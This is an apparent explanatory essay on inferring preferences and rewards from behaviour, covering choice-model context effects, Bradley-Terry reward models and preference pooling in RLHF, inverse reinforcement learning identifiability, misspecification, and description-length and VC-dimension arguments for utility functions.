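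Srivastava and Schrater conclude that theorists should stop assigning absolute utilities to options. Fixed utilities can produce the diner's choices if steak cooked well and steak cooked badly each have their own, but a single fixed utility for "steak" cannot. Similarly, fixed utilities for tea in two kinds of house explained why the guest stayed at home. The Paris and London case is harder to explain this way, since a trip without coffee reveals very little about London.

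De Peuter and colleagues compare several models that keep a stable utility function but let the menu affect how people act on it. In one, by Amanda Bower and Laura Balzano, people look only at the attributes that vary most across the menu. The linear context logit, by Kiran Tomlinson and Austin Benson, adjusts the weight on each attribute according to the average attributes of the options on the menu. It learns these adjustments from data, without assuming anything about psychology. If the hotels on offer are all expensive, for instance, people may put more weight on review scores.

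De Peuter and colleagues build on a model by Andrew Howes and others, which treats the effect as a sensible response to uncertainty. The traveller is unsure how much she would enjoy each trip, but she can easily see that London with coffee is better than London without it. Beating another option is some evidence that a trip is good, so her estimate for London with coffee goes up. She then takes the trip with the highest estimate. The exact calculation is too slow to fit to data, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate it. They also combined the model with the adjustable weights of the linear context logit.

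They fitted each model to part of four sets of human choices and tested it on the rest. The scores below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Choices | Logit | Bower and Balzano | Linear context logit | Noisy-comparison model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
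| Cars | 7,414 | 7,416 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rented properties | 103,669 | 103,711 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The best model in each row improves on the plain logit by only 2% to 6%, even though the researchers who collected the hotel and property data designed their menus to provoke context effects.

The difference was much larger when De Peuter and colleagues checked the utilities. In the data on voting districts, people had picked the more compact of two districts, and small groups had separately ranked six sets of districts. The paper measured how well the ranking implied by each fitted utility function agreed with the groups' rankings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The logit scored 0.16, the linear context logit 0.29 and the noisy-comparison model 0.62, even though the linear context logit had predicted new choices between districts better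 than the noisy-comparison model did. The fits differed between the two tests, because the ranking test used extra penalties to keep the models simple. An observer who picks a model only by how well it predicts choices may therefore end up with a worse account of what people value.

### Reward models and pooled judgements

The logit for two options has another name, the Bradley-Terry model, and AI developers use it to train language models on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A neural network called a reward model gives each response a score, and the developer adjusts the network by maximum likelihood, assuming that the probability of preferring response A to response B is

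1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

This is the method the observer used for the commuter, with a neural network in place of the weighted sum of cost and time. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. (Another method, direct preference optimisation, does without a separate reward model by using a relation that economists already knew from dynamic discrete choice, the extension of these models to sequences of decisions.)

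The same limits on identification apply here. A gap of 1 between two scores means people choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, whether they care a great deal or hardly at all. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes none of the probabilities, so the comparisons can't show whether a good answer to one question is better than a good answer to another.

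Reward models usually pool the judgements of many people into one set of scores. Suppose 60% of users strongly prefer short answers and 40% strongly prefer long ones. The model fits a utility gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, in favour of short answers. It would fit the same gap if every user slightly preferred short answers and chose them 60% of the time. Giving everyone short answers is reasonable if all users share that slight preference, but when users are split, it leaves 40% of them with answers they strongly dislike.

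Pooling can even reverse a majority's preference. Suppose there are three styles of answer, A, B and C. Suppose also that 55% of users rank A first, B second and C third, and the other 45% rank B first, C second and A third. Every user always chooses according to their ranking, and the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair.

| Comparison | Actual share preferring the first style | Share under the fitted scores |
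|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A wins a majority against each of the other options, but B gets the highest score. When every pair comes up equally often, maximum likelihood ranks the options by their average share of wins. B's average is 72.5% because everyone prefers it to C, while A's is only 55%. If the developer had left out C, A would have had the highest score. *Preferences and How to Learn Them* explains that when a model has the wrong form, fitting it gives the version closest to the observed probabilities, by a standard statistical measure of distance. Here the closest version ranks B above A, even though a majority prefers A to B.

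It isn't obvious that A should win, since B is nobody's last choice and someone might reasonably pick it as a compromise. But a developer who fits a reward model has chosen that rule, perhaps without noticing, and the result then depends on which styles happened to be in the comparisons. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings avoids every difficulty of this kind. Thurstone was also wary of pooling. He thought it safe to treat a group of judges like one judge with varying impressions if the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the samples.

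A developer can instead fit different utilities for different users, but a new user may have made only a few choices. Correlations between preferences can help. For example, MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* notes that someone who likes independent films may also like foreign ones. The ordinary logit assumes independent noise, so it can't use a user's liking for one film to predict their liking for another. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues report that their correlated model improved personalised predictions on several real datasets. However, to estimate the correlations, a developer has to show people three responses at a time instead of the standard two.

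## Inferring rewards from sequences of actions

In the examples so far, the agent mostly took an option for its own sake, but many actions only make sense because of what follows. Someone who walks to the library in the rain probably doesn't enjoy getting wet, but an observer who fitted a logit to her choices between walking and staying at home would give the wet walk the higher utility. To avoid this mistake, the observer has to work out how much of an action's appeal comes from the action itself and how much from its consequences.

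### States, policies and rewards

Suppose a person decides every hour whether to spend the next one at home or in the library. Her state is everything about her situation that affects what can happen next, which here is just her location. Her policy is a rule for what she does in each state, such as "at home, walk to the library; in the library, stay". A reward function R(s,a) assigns a number to each action a in each state s, and she wants the total reward to be as high as possible. Later rewards usually count for less. She multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

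Suppose a person gets a reward of 1 for each hour in the library, −1 for each walk, and 0 for each hour at home. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, walking to the library and staying there is worth −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which comes to 8, so she goes. If γ is 0.4, the same plan is worth about −0.33, so she stays at home. An observer who only sees her stay at home can't tell whether she dislikes the library or cares little about later hours.

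The value of a state, V(s), is the total she can expect from there if she acts as well as possible. The library is worth 10 when γ is 0.9, and home is worth 8. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[V(s')],

where s' is the next state and E averages over the places the action might lead. Walking to the library is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The observer sees which actions have a high Q, and has to work back to R.

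### Inverse reinforcement learning

In 1964, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer could recover a controller's cost function from its optimal behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to help machines learn skills from experts, and to find out what reward natural systems, such as animals, maximise. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they considered the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a reward for driving might need only a few weights for speed, safety and comfort, whereas a policy has to cover every situation on the road.

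Ng and Russell assumed that an agent always acts optimally, and worked out all the reward functions that fit its policy. In each state, the agent's action must be at least as valuable as any other, if it follows its policy afterwards. For example, if a person can be at home or in the library, her reward depends only on where she is, and she always goes to the library and stays there, the condition reduces to R(library) ≥ R(home). Rewards of 1 for the library and 0 for home fit, and so do 0 for the library and −1 for home, which would mean that she is escaping from home. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, just as a utility function that gives every basket of goods the same number fits any purchases.

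Among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell looked for one that made the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. They limited the size of the rewards, since otherwise the margin could grow indefinitely, and added a penalty that favoured rewards of zero in most states. In the library example, with rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this method assigns a reward of 1 to the library and −1 to home if the penalty is less than 1.8 per unit of reward. If the penalty is higher, both rewards are zero. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so whether she appears to want anything depends on the penalty the observer chooses.

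"Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Ng and Russell, 2000) also covers the more realistic case where the observer has only some recorded sequences of actions. The observer guesses a reward function, computes the best policy for it, and then adjusts the function so that the recorded behaviour earns more reward than that policy. The observer repeats these steps, each time comparing the recorded behaviour with all the policies computed so far.

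### Maximum entropy agents and bus engines

Real agents don't always act the same way in the same situation. From 2008 onwards, Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed a version of inverse reinforcement learning that allows for this. It assumes that the agent maximises the discounted sum of R(s,a) − log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The second term is a bonus for unpredictability, and its average is the entropy of the agent's choice. An action the agent takes 27% of the time earns a bonus of 1.31, and one it takes 73% of the time earns 0.31.

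The best policy for such an agent is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), with V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s,a)) over the actions.

This is the logit formula with Q in place of utility, and the noise again has a fixed scale. The formula rules out a zero reward in most cases. If she has two actions in every state and nothing brings any reward, she would choose each action half the time, so a zero reward can't explain why she walks to the library 73% of the time.

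Economists had already derived the same formula in a different way. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), John Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to replace each bus's engine. Rust defined the state as the bus's mileage since its last new engine. A static model would explain these decisions poorly. Suppose a new engine costs £5,000 and saves £200 a month in repairs. No single month's saving covers the cost, but with a monthly discount factor of 0.99, three years of savings are worth about £6,000.

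Rust assumed that Zurcher also noticed things missing from the records, such as an engine that sounded rough, and that these unrecorded influences followed the Gumbel distribution McFadden had used. Zurcher's choice probabilities are then the same as those of a maximum entropy agent with the same rewards. The Gumbel noise adds a constant to every V, which does not affect his choices. Rust estimated the costs by maximum likelihood. For each guess at the costs, he had to compute the value of every mileage under the best plan.

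Economists call models like this dynamic discrete choice models. Unlike Ziebart's agent, Zurcher gains nothing from being unpredictable, and someone who saw everything he saw could predict his choices perfectly.

### How much the behaviour leaves open

Suppose the observer watches a maximum entropy agent for so long that they know its policy exactly. They also know γ and where each action leads. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out precisely which rewards are still possible. Taking logarithms of the policy formula gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Replacing Q by its definition and rearranging gives

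R(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

The observer doesn't know the value function V, but Cao and colleagues proved that for any function V of the states, the formula gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and has V as its value function.

With a single state, the choice of V hardly matters, because V only adds the same constant to every action's reward, and that constant never affects which action is chosen. Take two actions chosen 73% and 27% of the time, and γ = 0.9. If V = 0, the rewards are log 0.73 and log 0.27, or about −0.31 and −1.31. If V = 10, the observer adds 10 and subtracts 9, which gives about 0.69 and −0.31. The gap between the rewards is about 1 in both cases.

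If there are n states with k actions in each, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state, and only one of them is the harmless constant.

Suppose our library-goer chooses the library for her next hour 73% of the time, wherever she is now, and γ is again 0.9. With the value of home set to 0, the table gives the rewards for three possible values of the library. All three fit her behaviour perfectly.

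| | Likes choosing the library: V = 0 | Likes being there: V = 1.105 | Dislikes the walk there: V = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for walking to the library | −0.31 | −1.31 | −2.11 |
| Reward for staying at home | −1.31 | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Reward for staying in the library | −0.31 | −0.20 | −0.11 |
| Reward for walking home | −1.31 | −0.20 | 0.69 |
| How often she sets out if the road floods | 73% | 50% | 31% |

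When V is 0, her reward is 1 higher whenever she picks the library, as if she were rewarded for the choice itself. When V is 1.105, only her location matters. She gets 1.1 more reward for an hour in the library than for an hour at home, and doesn't mind the walk. When V is 2, she would rather stay at home than walk to the library, but she goes because she enjoys being there and walking back.

As long as the road is open, the observer doesn't need to know which is right. But suppose the road floods, and anyone who sets out has to turn back. Both actions now leave her at home, so only the immediate rewards matter. If she likes choosing the library, she still sets out 73% of the time. If she likes being there, she has no reason to prefer either action, and sets out half the time. If she dislikes the walk, she sets out only 31% of the time.

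Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of his profession. People's decision rules depend on their circumstances, so a model fitted to behaviour under one government policy may fail when that policy changes. Cao and colleagues also point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly treat the agent as short-sighted, which amounts to making V constant. The reward is then log π(a|s) plus a constant, so it only restates the agent's policy.

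The formula covers rewards that depend on the state and the action. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lets the reward also depend on where the action leads, and shows that this creates further ambiguity. Before the flood, every walk from home ended in the library, so the observer has never seen one end back at home and has to guess whether it would bring the same reward.

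### What narrows the ambiguity

The observer can also use the flood to identify the rewards. If she sets out half the time while the road is closed, V must be 1.105, and the observer knows all four rewards apart from a constant. Cao and colleagues prove that, in general, two environments are enough if they differ sufficiently in where actions lead or in the discount factor, and if the same reward applies in both.

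In practice, the differences need to be substantial. Suppose the road doesn't flood, but one walk in 20 fails. She now sets out 73% of the time if she likes choosing the library, and 72.7% if she likes being there. The theorem still applies, but the observer would need tens of thousands of decisions to tell the two apart.

An observer who can design the environments can learn faster. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), consider an agent that acts optimally, with a reward that depends only on the state. If the observer can place the agent in any environment, which few observers of people can do, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

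Different discount factors can substitute for different environments. Suppose someone else has the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5. If they both like choosing the library, he also chooses it 73% of the time, because the future doesn't affect this choice. If they both like being there, he chooses it 63% of the time, because he cares less about where he will be in an hour. The observer has to know both discount factors and be right that the two people want the same things, an assumption that is hard to defend for two people chosen at random.

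A deadline helps for a similar reason. Her last decision affects no later rewards, so it depends only on the immediate ones. The three rewards in the table then predict 73%, 50% and 31% again. Kim and colleagues analysed this case for environments without chance in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to those with chance. The observer has to assume that the reward stays the same as the deadline approaches.

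Economists more often fix part of the reward by assumption. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that if the observer knows the discount factor and the noise distribution, fixing the reward of one action in every state determines the rest. The formula then gives one equation and one unknown V for each state.

The choice of action matters a great deal, however. If the observer assumes that choosing home always brings a reward of 0, then choosing the library always brings 1, as in the first column of the table. If the observer assumes instead that staying put always brings 0, walking to the library brings 9.9 and walking home brings −9.9. Both assumptions fit her behaviour, but during a flood, an observer who made the second would expect her to set out almost every time. Economists can sometimes justify such an assumption, for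 example when a firm that leaves a market earns nothing there. It is harder to say which of a person's everyday actions has a reward of exactly zero.

The observer can also assume that the reward has a simple structure. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that change over time, as when an agent explores, gets thirsty and then wants to go home. If the reward can be different at every step, the ambiguity is even greater. They propose two ways to reduce it. One is to pick the fitting reward that changes least often. The other is to look for rewards that are combinations of as few features as possible, such as "at home" and "at the water". (In mathematical terms, this is a matrix of low rank.)

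They tested the first idea on a simulated 5 × 5 grid where the reward changed five times over 50 steps. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes. With 200,000 recorded journeys it found about one on average, and it needed 8 million to find all five reliably. With less data, a reward that changes less often fits within the margin of error, so the algorithm returns that reward instead.

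The second idea did well when the environment changed. Shehab and colleagues learned a reward from the exact policy in an open grid and used it to predict behaviour in a grid with barriers. The predictions had a log-likelihood of −1.252 (higher is better), compared with −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 for a standard maximum entropy method that assumes a constant reward. In a grid with "sticky" squares, the scores were −1.244, −1.222 and −1.328, respectively. These are good results, but the method's assumption was correct in these tests because the true reward was a combination of two features.

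In the library example, "1 more for choosing the library" and "1.1 more for being in the library" are about equally simple but have different implications for the flood, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

### Errors in the assumed model of behaviour

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Skalse and Abate note that the standard models of this are simple forms of noisy optimality, and that data from people differ visibly from data simulated with these models. A wrong model matters less if the observer only wants a machine to imitate someone, since a wrong reward may still produce the right behaviour. It can be much more harmful if the aim is to find out what a person wants.

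A fairly small change in the assumed discount factor, γ, can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose someone is equally likely to start either of two training courses, one leading to a prize of 100 after ten years and the other to a prize of 50 after three. If γ is 0.9 a year, the prizes are worth 34.9 and 36.5 today, so the observer concludes that she finds the ten-year course slightly more pleasant, by 1.6. If γ is 0.95, they are worth 59.9 and 42.9, and the observer concludes that she finds the ten-year course less pleasant, by 17.

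A small error in the observer's model of the noise can also cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose an agent carelessly presses the wrong one of two buttons 1% of the time, whatever the buttons do. An observer who assumes a maximum entropy agent infers that the buttons' rewards differ by log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, whether the wrong button makes weak coffee or starts a fire. The observer can therefore underestimate the harm by any amount, even though its model is wrong about only one press in a hundred.

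If an observer misjudges only the overall scale of the noise, every inferred reward will be off by the same factor. This error is harmless because it doesn't change how the agent ranks its plans.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate began working out exactly which errors each standard model of behaviour can tolerate. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured how large the resulting errors in the reward could be, and concluded that even very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This conclusion doesn't establish how often such large errors occur with real people. Skalse and Abate do cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in practice, but that the errors shrink as the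 model improves.

Researchers have therefore tried to make the models more realistic. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that most algorithms assume exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Many people would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days over £100 in 30. No single discount factor explains both choices. Owain Evans and colleagues built a model that approximates hyperbolic discounting, which allows such reversals, and others have added attitudes to risk. Rohin Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn the model of behaviour from data, but reported serious practical difficulties. Learning the model and the reward together from the same behaviour also raises further problems.

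### Acting without knowing the reward

If someone who has to act on an agent's behalf can't collect more data, they are left with a set of rewards that all fit the observed behaviour. Most algorithms pick one of them and treat it as the true reward. Two papers from 2025 describe attempts to improve on this.

Suppose three rewards fit the observed actions equally well, and a helper has to choose between two plans. The cautious plan is worth 1 under all three rewards. The bold plan is worth 5 under two of them and −4 under the third. A helper who goes by the average chooses the bold plan, which averages 2. But the bold plan could turn out 5 worse than the cautious one, whereas the cautious plan could turn out at most 4 worse, so a helper who wants to limit the worst possible loss relative to the other plan chooses the cautious one.

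Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend limiting the worst-case loss and reporting how large it could be. In their example, a simulated person, Alice, gives different rewards to passing a ball, a square and a triangle on a road. The observer wants to know how strongly she prefers one way of driving to another, and has six pieces of evidence from demonstrations and comparisons. The rewards that fit this evidence put the strength of her preference anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. An observer who chooses the midpoint, 0.2, can be wrong by at most 0.82, while one who picks a fitting reward arbitrarily could be wrong by 1.64. The true figure was 0.39. Because the range includes zero, it shows that the observer can't be sure which way of driving Alice prefers.

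In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli argue that preparing for the worst can be too conservative and is often hard to compute. They prefer the plan with the highest average value. Because a plan's value is a weighted sum of rewards, this is also the best plan for the average reward, so the helper can average the rewards first and then plan once. They give a formula for this average.

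The answer still depends on how much weight each reward function gets. An earlier method gave equal weight to every reward function with values between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this isn't neutral, because some policies are then optimal far more often than others. They choose weights that make every policy equally likely before the observer has seen anything. This is also a substantive assumption, because it makes someone who walks back and forth between home and the library every hour, without ever stopping to read, as likely as someone who goes to the library and stays.

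## Why a utility function that fits must also be compressed

Someone who chooses between every possible pair of 1,000 films makes 499,500 choices, which an observer can record in one bit each. If the choices follow a ranking, the observer can record the ranking instead, which takes about 8,530 bits. If the ranking comes from a weighted sum of ten attributes, such as a film's length, its age and how funny it is, the observer needs only the ten weights, which take 160 bits at 16 bits each.

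The weights are useless without the attributes. Suppose the observer has to supply a table that scores each film on all ten attributes, with 8 bits per score. The table takes 80,000 bits, over nine times as many as the ranking, so for a single viewer the ranking is the shorter description. The table and weights become shorter than the rankings when the observer can use the table for at least ten viewers. Ten sets of weights and one table take 81,600 bits, while ten rankings take about 85,300. The table also lets the observer make predictions about new films, an advantage not included in the bit count.

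A program that reads a film's running time from a file is short, so defining that attribute adds almost nothing to the length of the description. But a program that judges how funny a film is would be very long. The figure of 160 bits therefore assumes that the observer's language already contains the attributes. The observer also has to fix the language before seeing the choices. Otherwise they could add a one-letter word meaning "this viewer's ranking" and claim to have compressed the ranking to a single letter.

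The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes this length by no more than the size of a translator between them. For long records the difference hardly matters, but a translator can easily be longer than 160 bits, so the choice of language can determine which of two short utility functions has the shorter program.

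*Recovering Utility* points out that, of the many utility functions that give the same ranking, only some have a convenient form. An observer who only wants the ranking can therefore write down the shortest of these functions without changing the ranking.

### Two-part description length

Real choices rarely follow a utility function exactly, so the observer has to pay for the exceptions too. A two-part description consists of the utility function and then the choices, written in a code that uses the function's predictions. Its length is

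bits for the function + bits for the choices given the function.

Encoding a choice takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the function gives that choice. If the function gives one of two options a probability of 73%, encoding the choice takes 0.45 bits when the person picks that option and 1.89 bits when she picks the other. If she picks the likelier option 73% of the time, the average is 0.84 bits per choice, compared with 1 bit in the plain record.

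Each choice therefore saves about 0.16 bits, so a 160-bit function makes up for its own length only after about 1,000 choices. If it predicted every choice with 99% confidence and was right that often, it would need 174. At 55%, it would need about 22,000. A full ranking of the 1,000 films, with predictions of 73%, would need about 54,000. Overconfidence makes the record longer. If the function predicts with 73% confidence but the person takes the predicted option only 60% of the time, each choice takes 1.03 bits to record, compared with 1 bit without a function.

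Under this measure, two trivial functions from earlier sections give descriptions at least as long as the plain record. A function that gives 1 to whatever the person chose and 0 to everything else takes one bit per choice to write down, and the choices then need no further bits. A function that gives every option the same utility is very short, but each choice still takes a full bit to record.

The length of a function also depends on how precisely the observer writes the weights. With weights for cost and time, the bus-and-train commuter's 200 choices take 184 bits instead of 200, not counting the weights themselves. Two 16-bit weights would add 32 bits, twice what they save. If the observer picks each weight from a list of 32 values, fixed in advance and including the right ones, the weights add only 10 bits, and the full description is 6 bits shorter than the record.

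### Why short functions predict

Suppose an observer finds a function of at most 160 bits that correctly predicts all *n* of a set of randomly drawn choices. A function that is wrong about more than 5% of choices has less than a 0.95ⁿ chance of predicting all *n* correctly. There are about 2¹⁶⁰ functions the observer could have written in 160 bits, so the chance that any function this inaccurate fits every choice is at most 2¹⁶⁰ × 0.95ⁿ. After 2,221 choices, this is below 5%. The observer can then be fairly confident that a function that fits will predict at least 95% of new choices drawn in the same way.

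The argument fails for the copying function because that function grows by one bit with every choice. The limit becomes 2ⁿ × 0.95ⁿ, which increases with n. Afriat's function also grows with the record, and Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, warn that functions whose descriptions are as long as the data tend to overfit.

Nothing in the argument requires the world to be simple. It works because there are few short functions, and any other list of 2¹⁶⁰ functions, fixed in advance, would give the same guarantee. What the observer needs is a list that includes a function close to the person's behaviour. (Whether the shortest function that fits is also the right account of what she wants is a separate question.)

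Counting the functions in a class overstates the data needed, because many functions give nearly the same answers. A finer measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of questions to which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Salant (2007), in *On the learnability of majority rule*, notes that it can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions in the class. So if every function in a class fits in 160 bits, the class's VC dimension is about 160 at most.

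For rankings of *n* options, with questions about pairs, the VC dimension is *n* − 1, a result Salant credits to Gil Kalai. A short argument shows why:

1. Ask the person to compare one film with each of the other *n* − 1. Any pattern of answers fits some ranking, because the observer can put the films that beat it above it and the rest below.
2. Now take any *n* different pairs of films, and draw a line between the two films in each pair. With *n* films and *n* lines, some of the lines must form a loop.
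3. Suppose the answers go round the loop, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No ranking fits them, so no set of *n* questions allows every pattern.

For the 1,000 films, the three descriptions compare as follows.

| What the observer assumes | Bits to write down | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 499,500 | 499,500 |
| The answers follow a ranking | 8,530 | 999 |
| The ranking is a weighted sum of ten known attributes | 160 | about 10 |

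The last figure follows from a general result on weighted sums that Chase and Prasad (2018) quote in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*. With ten weights, the dimension lies between 9 and 11.

They also show that the best learning method needs a number of randomly drawn choices proportional to (*d* + log(1/*δ*))/ε, where *d* is the VC dimension, ε is the highest error rate the observer will accept, and *δ* is the highest acceptable probability that the method fails. With ε and *δ* both at 5%, and ignoring the constant, this is about 20,000 choices for the ranking and 260 for the weights. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of choices guarantees good predictions.

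### Flexible models of uncertainty

Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, worked out how the VC dimension depends on the theory of choice. They imagine a theorist who picks the questions for an experiment and a journal editor who distrusts her. If she asks too few questions, she may have picked ones where any combination of answers would have fitted her theory. The VC dimension is the largest number of questions she could pick in this way.

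Basu and Echenique study bets on uncertain events, and leave aside risk, where the agent knows the probabilities. In expected utility theory, the agent gives each state of the world a probability. They assume that she values money at face value, so the observer has to find only these probabilities. The VC dimension then grows in proportion to the number of states. With ten states, 11 questions are enough to guarantee that the theory can't fit every possible pattern of answers.

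People often violate expected utility theory by avoiding bets with unknown odds. Choquet expected utility, one of the theories that allow for this, has the agent give a weight to every event, and the weight of two separate events combined need not equal the sum of their weights. Ten states make 1,024 events, so there are many more weights to find. The editor would need over 250 questions with ten states and over 180,000 with twenty.

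In another theory, max–min expected utility, the agent considers a set of probability distributions and judges each bet by the distribution that gives it the lowest expected utility. With three or more states, the VC dimension is infinite, because the set can have any number of corners and the observer can always add more to fit more answers. Limiting the number of corners makes the dimension finite.

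More realistic psychology doesn't always make a person harder to learn. Chase and Prasad studied choices between plans that pay different amounts over time. If the person can discount each period by any amount, as long as later periods count for less, the VC dimension is close to the number of periods. Under hyperbolic discounting, which allows people to reverse their preferences as a reward gets closer, it grows only with the logarithm of that number. The standard exponential model has the same kind of limit. The two models use different formulas for the weights, but each has only one number to estimate.

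Counting parameters isn't a reliable shortcut, though. Basu and Echenique note that some models with a single parameter have infinite VC dimension. One number with enough digits can encode an entire record of choices. Counting bits avoids this problem, because a number with a million digits takes millions of bits to write. A more practical problem with VC dimension, noted in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020), is that it is known for very few economic models.

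### Learning from purchases

For purchases, assuming that more is better doesn't guarantee predictions from a fixed amount of data. Suppose bread and cheese both cost £2, and a shopper has £10 in the first week and £1 more each week after that, for twenty weeks. Each week she spends everything on bread or everything on cheese. There are 1,048,576 ways she could do this, and all of them satisfy GARP. A basket bought with a larger budget was always too expensive in the weeks with smaller ones, so her revealed preferences can't form a cycle. By Afriat's theorem, an increasing, concave utility function fits each pattern. After nineteen weeks, the observer therefore can't be sure whether she will buy bread or cheese in the twentieth, and the same is true however many weeks there are.

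Beigman and Vohra (2006) proved in *Learning from revealed preference* that the class of all demand functions has unbounded complexity, so nobody can learn it from a finite sample with guaranteed accuracy. They also found restricted classes that are learnable. According to Zadimoghaddam and Roth, limiting jumps in demand is one restriction that works. A shopper who switches from all bread to all cheese for an extra pound would presumably violate it.

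The result is consistent with the theorem of Chambers and colleagues that estimates converge to a person's true preferences if more is always better. That theorem concerns what happens as the questions become more and more complete. Beigman and Vohra asked for a single number of purchases that would be enough for every possible shopper and every way of drawing prices and budgets, which is a much stronger requirement.

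Zadimoghaddam and Roth obtained such a number by assuming linear utility, in which each good has a fixed value per unit and the buyer can take at most one unit of each. She buys the good with the highest value per pound first, then the next, until her money runs out. If she takes coffee at £3 and leaves tea at £2, coffee is worth at least 1.5 times as much to her as tea. If she takes tea at £2 and leaves coffee at £4, coffee is worth at most twice as much. The observer can now predict her choice between the two whenever the price of coffee is less than 1.5 times or more than twice that of tea. Each purchase can narrow this range for some pair of goods, until the ratio of their prices rarely falls inside it.

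With *n* goods, their method needs a number of purchases proportional to *n*² ln(*n*²/*δ*)/*δ*, where *δ* is both the error rate and the chance of failure. For ten goods and a *δ* of 5%, that is about 15,000 purchases, ignoring the constant. *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) reduced this to the number of goods divided by the error rate, or 200 purchases, ignoring constants and logarithms.

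The proof uses compression directly. It relies on a learning method whose output depends only on a small subset of the purchases, roughly as many as there are goods. Someone who kept only those receipts, about ten of the 1,000, could reconstruct the same function and use it to predict the other 990. If the observer can set the prices, finding the weights exactly takes a number of questions roughly proportional to the number of bits in the weights. Ten 16-bit weights would take about 160 questions, again leaving out the constant.

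A short utility function can still be hard to maximise. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman proved that if any utility function fits a set of purchases, one that is easy to maximise also fits them. Zadimoghaddam and Roth point out that the easy function can't reliably predict what a buyer will choose if the buyer's true utility function is hard to maximise. If it could, it would provide a quick way to maximise the true function.

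### The case for leaving it to general compression

The LessWrong commenter who called compression the key problem was optimistic that general-purpose tools would solve it. This view now has more support. Developers train language models to predict text, and a model that predicts text better can compress it into fewer bits.

Such a system also needs fewer bits to specify each attribute. Suppose it has 65,536 concepts, including "funny" and "kind", that it learned for other purposes. Picking one of them takes 16 bits, so ten attributes with 16-bit weights take 320 bits. The full description of "kind" may be enormous, but the observer doesn't have to repeat it for each new person.

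However, general compression can't replace assumptions about the person. Beigman and Vohra's result applies to every learning method, including a perfect compressor. A compressor does better than their limit only when people's preferences happen to be ones it can describe briefly. Also, no program can find the shortest description of every record, although a short one is often good enough.

Compression alone may not recover a utility function, because a general compressor searches for the shortest description of whatever data it receives. Given a shopper's receipts, it may find a rule such as "buys what she bought last week, plus anything on the top shelf". This rule could predict her next basket very well without being a utility function.

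### The crystal spheres objection

An online critic of utility functions argued that they are the wrong way to encode human behaviour. Ancient astronomers described the planets with crystal spheres and could fit the observations by adding more spheres, but Newton's theory makes the same predictions in fewer bits. The critic thought that a description of a person's interests, and of how much she will tolerate before acting, would also be shorter than a utility function that predicted her equally well, but neither the critic nor the defenders of utility functions measured the lengths of the two descriptions.

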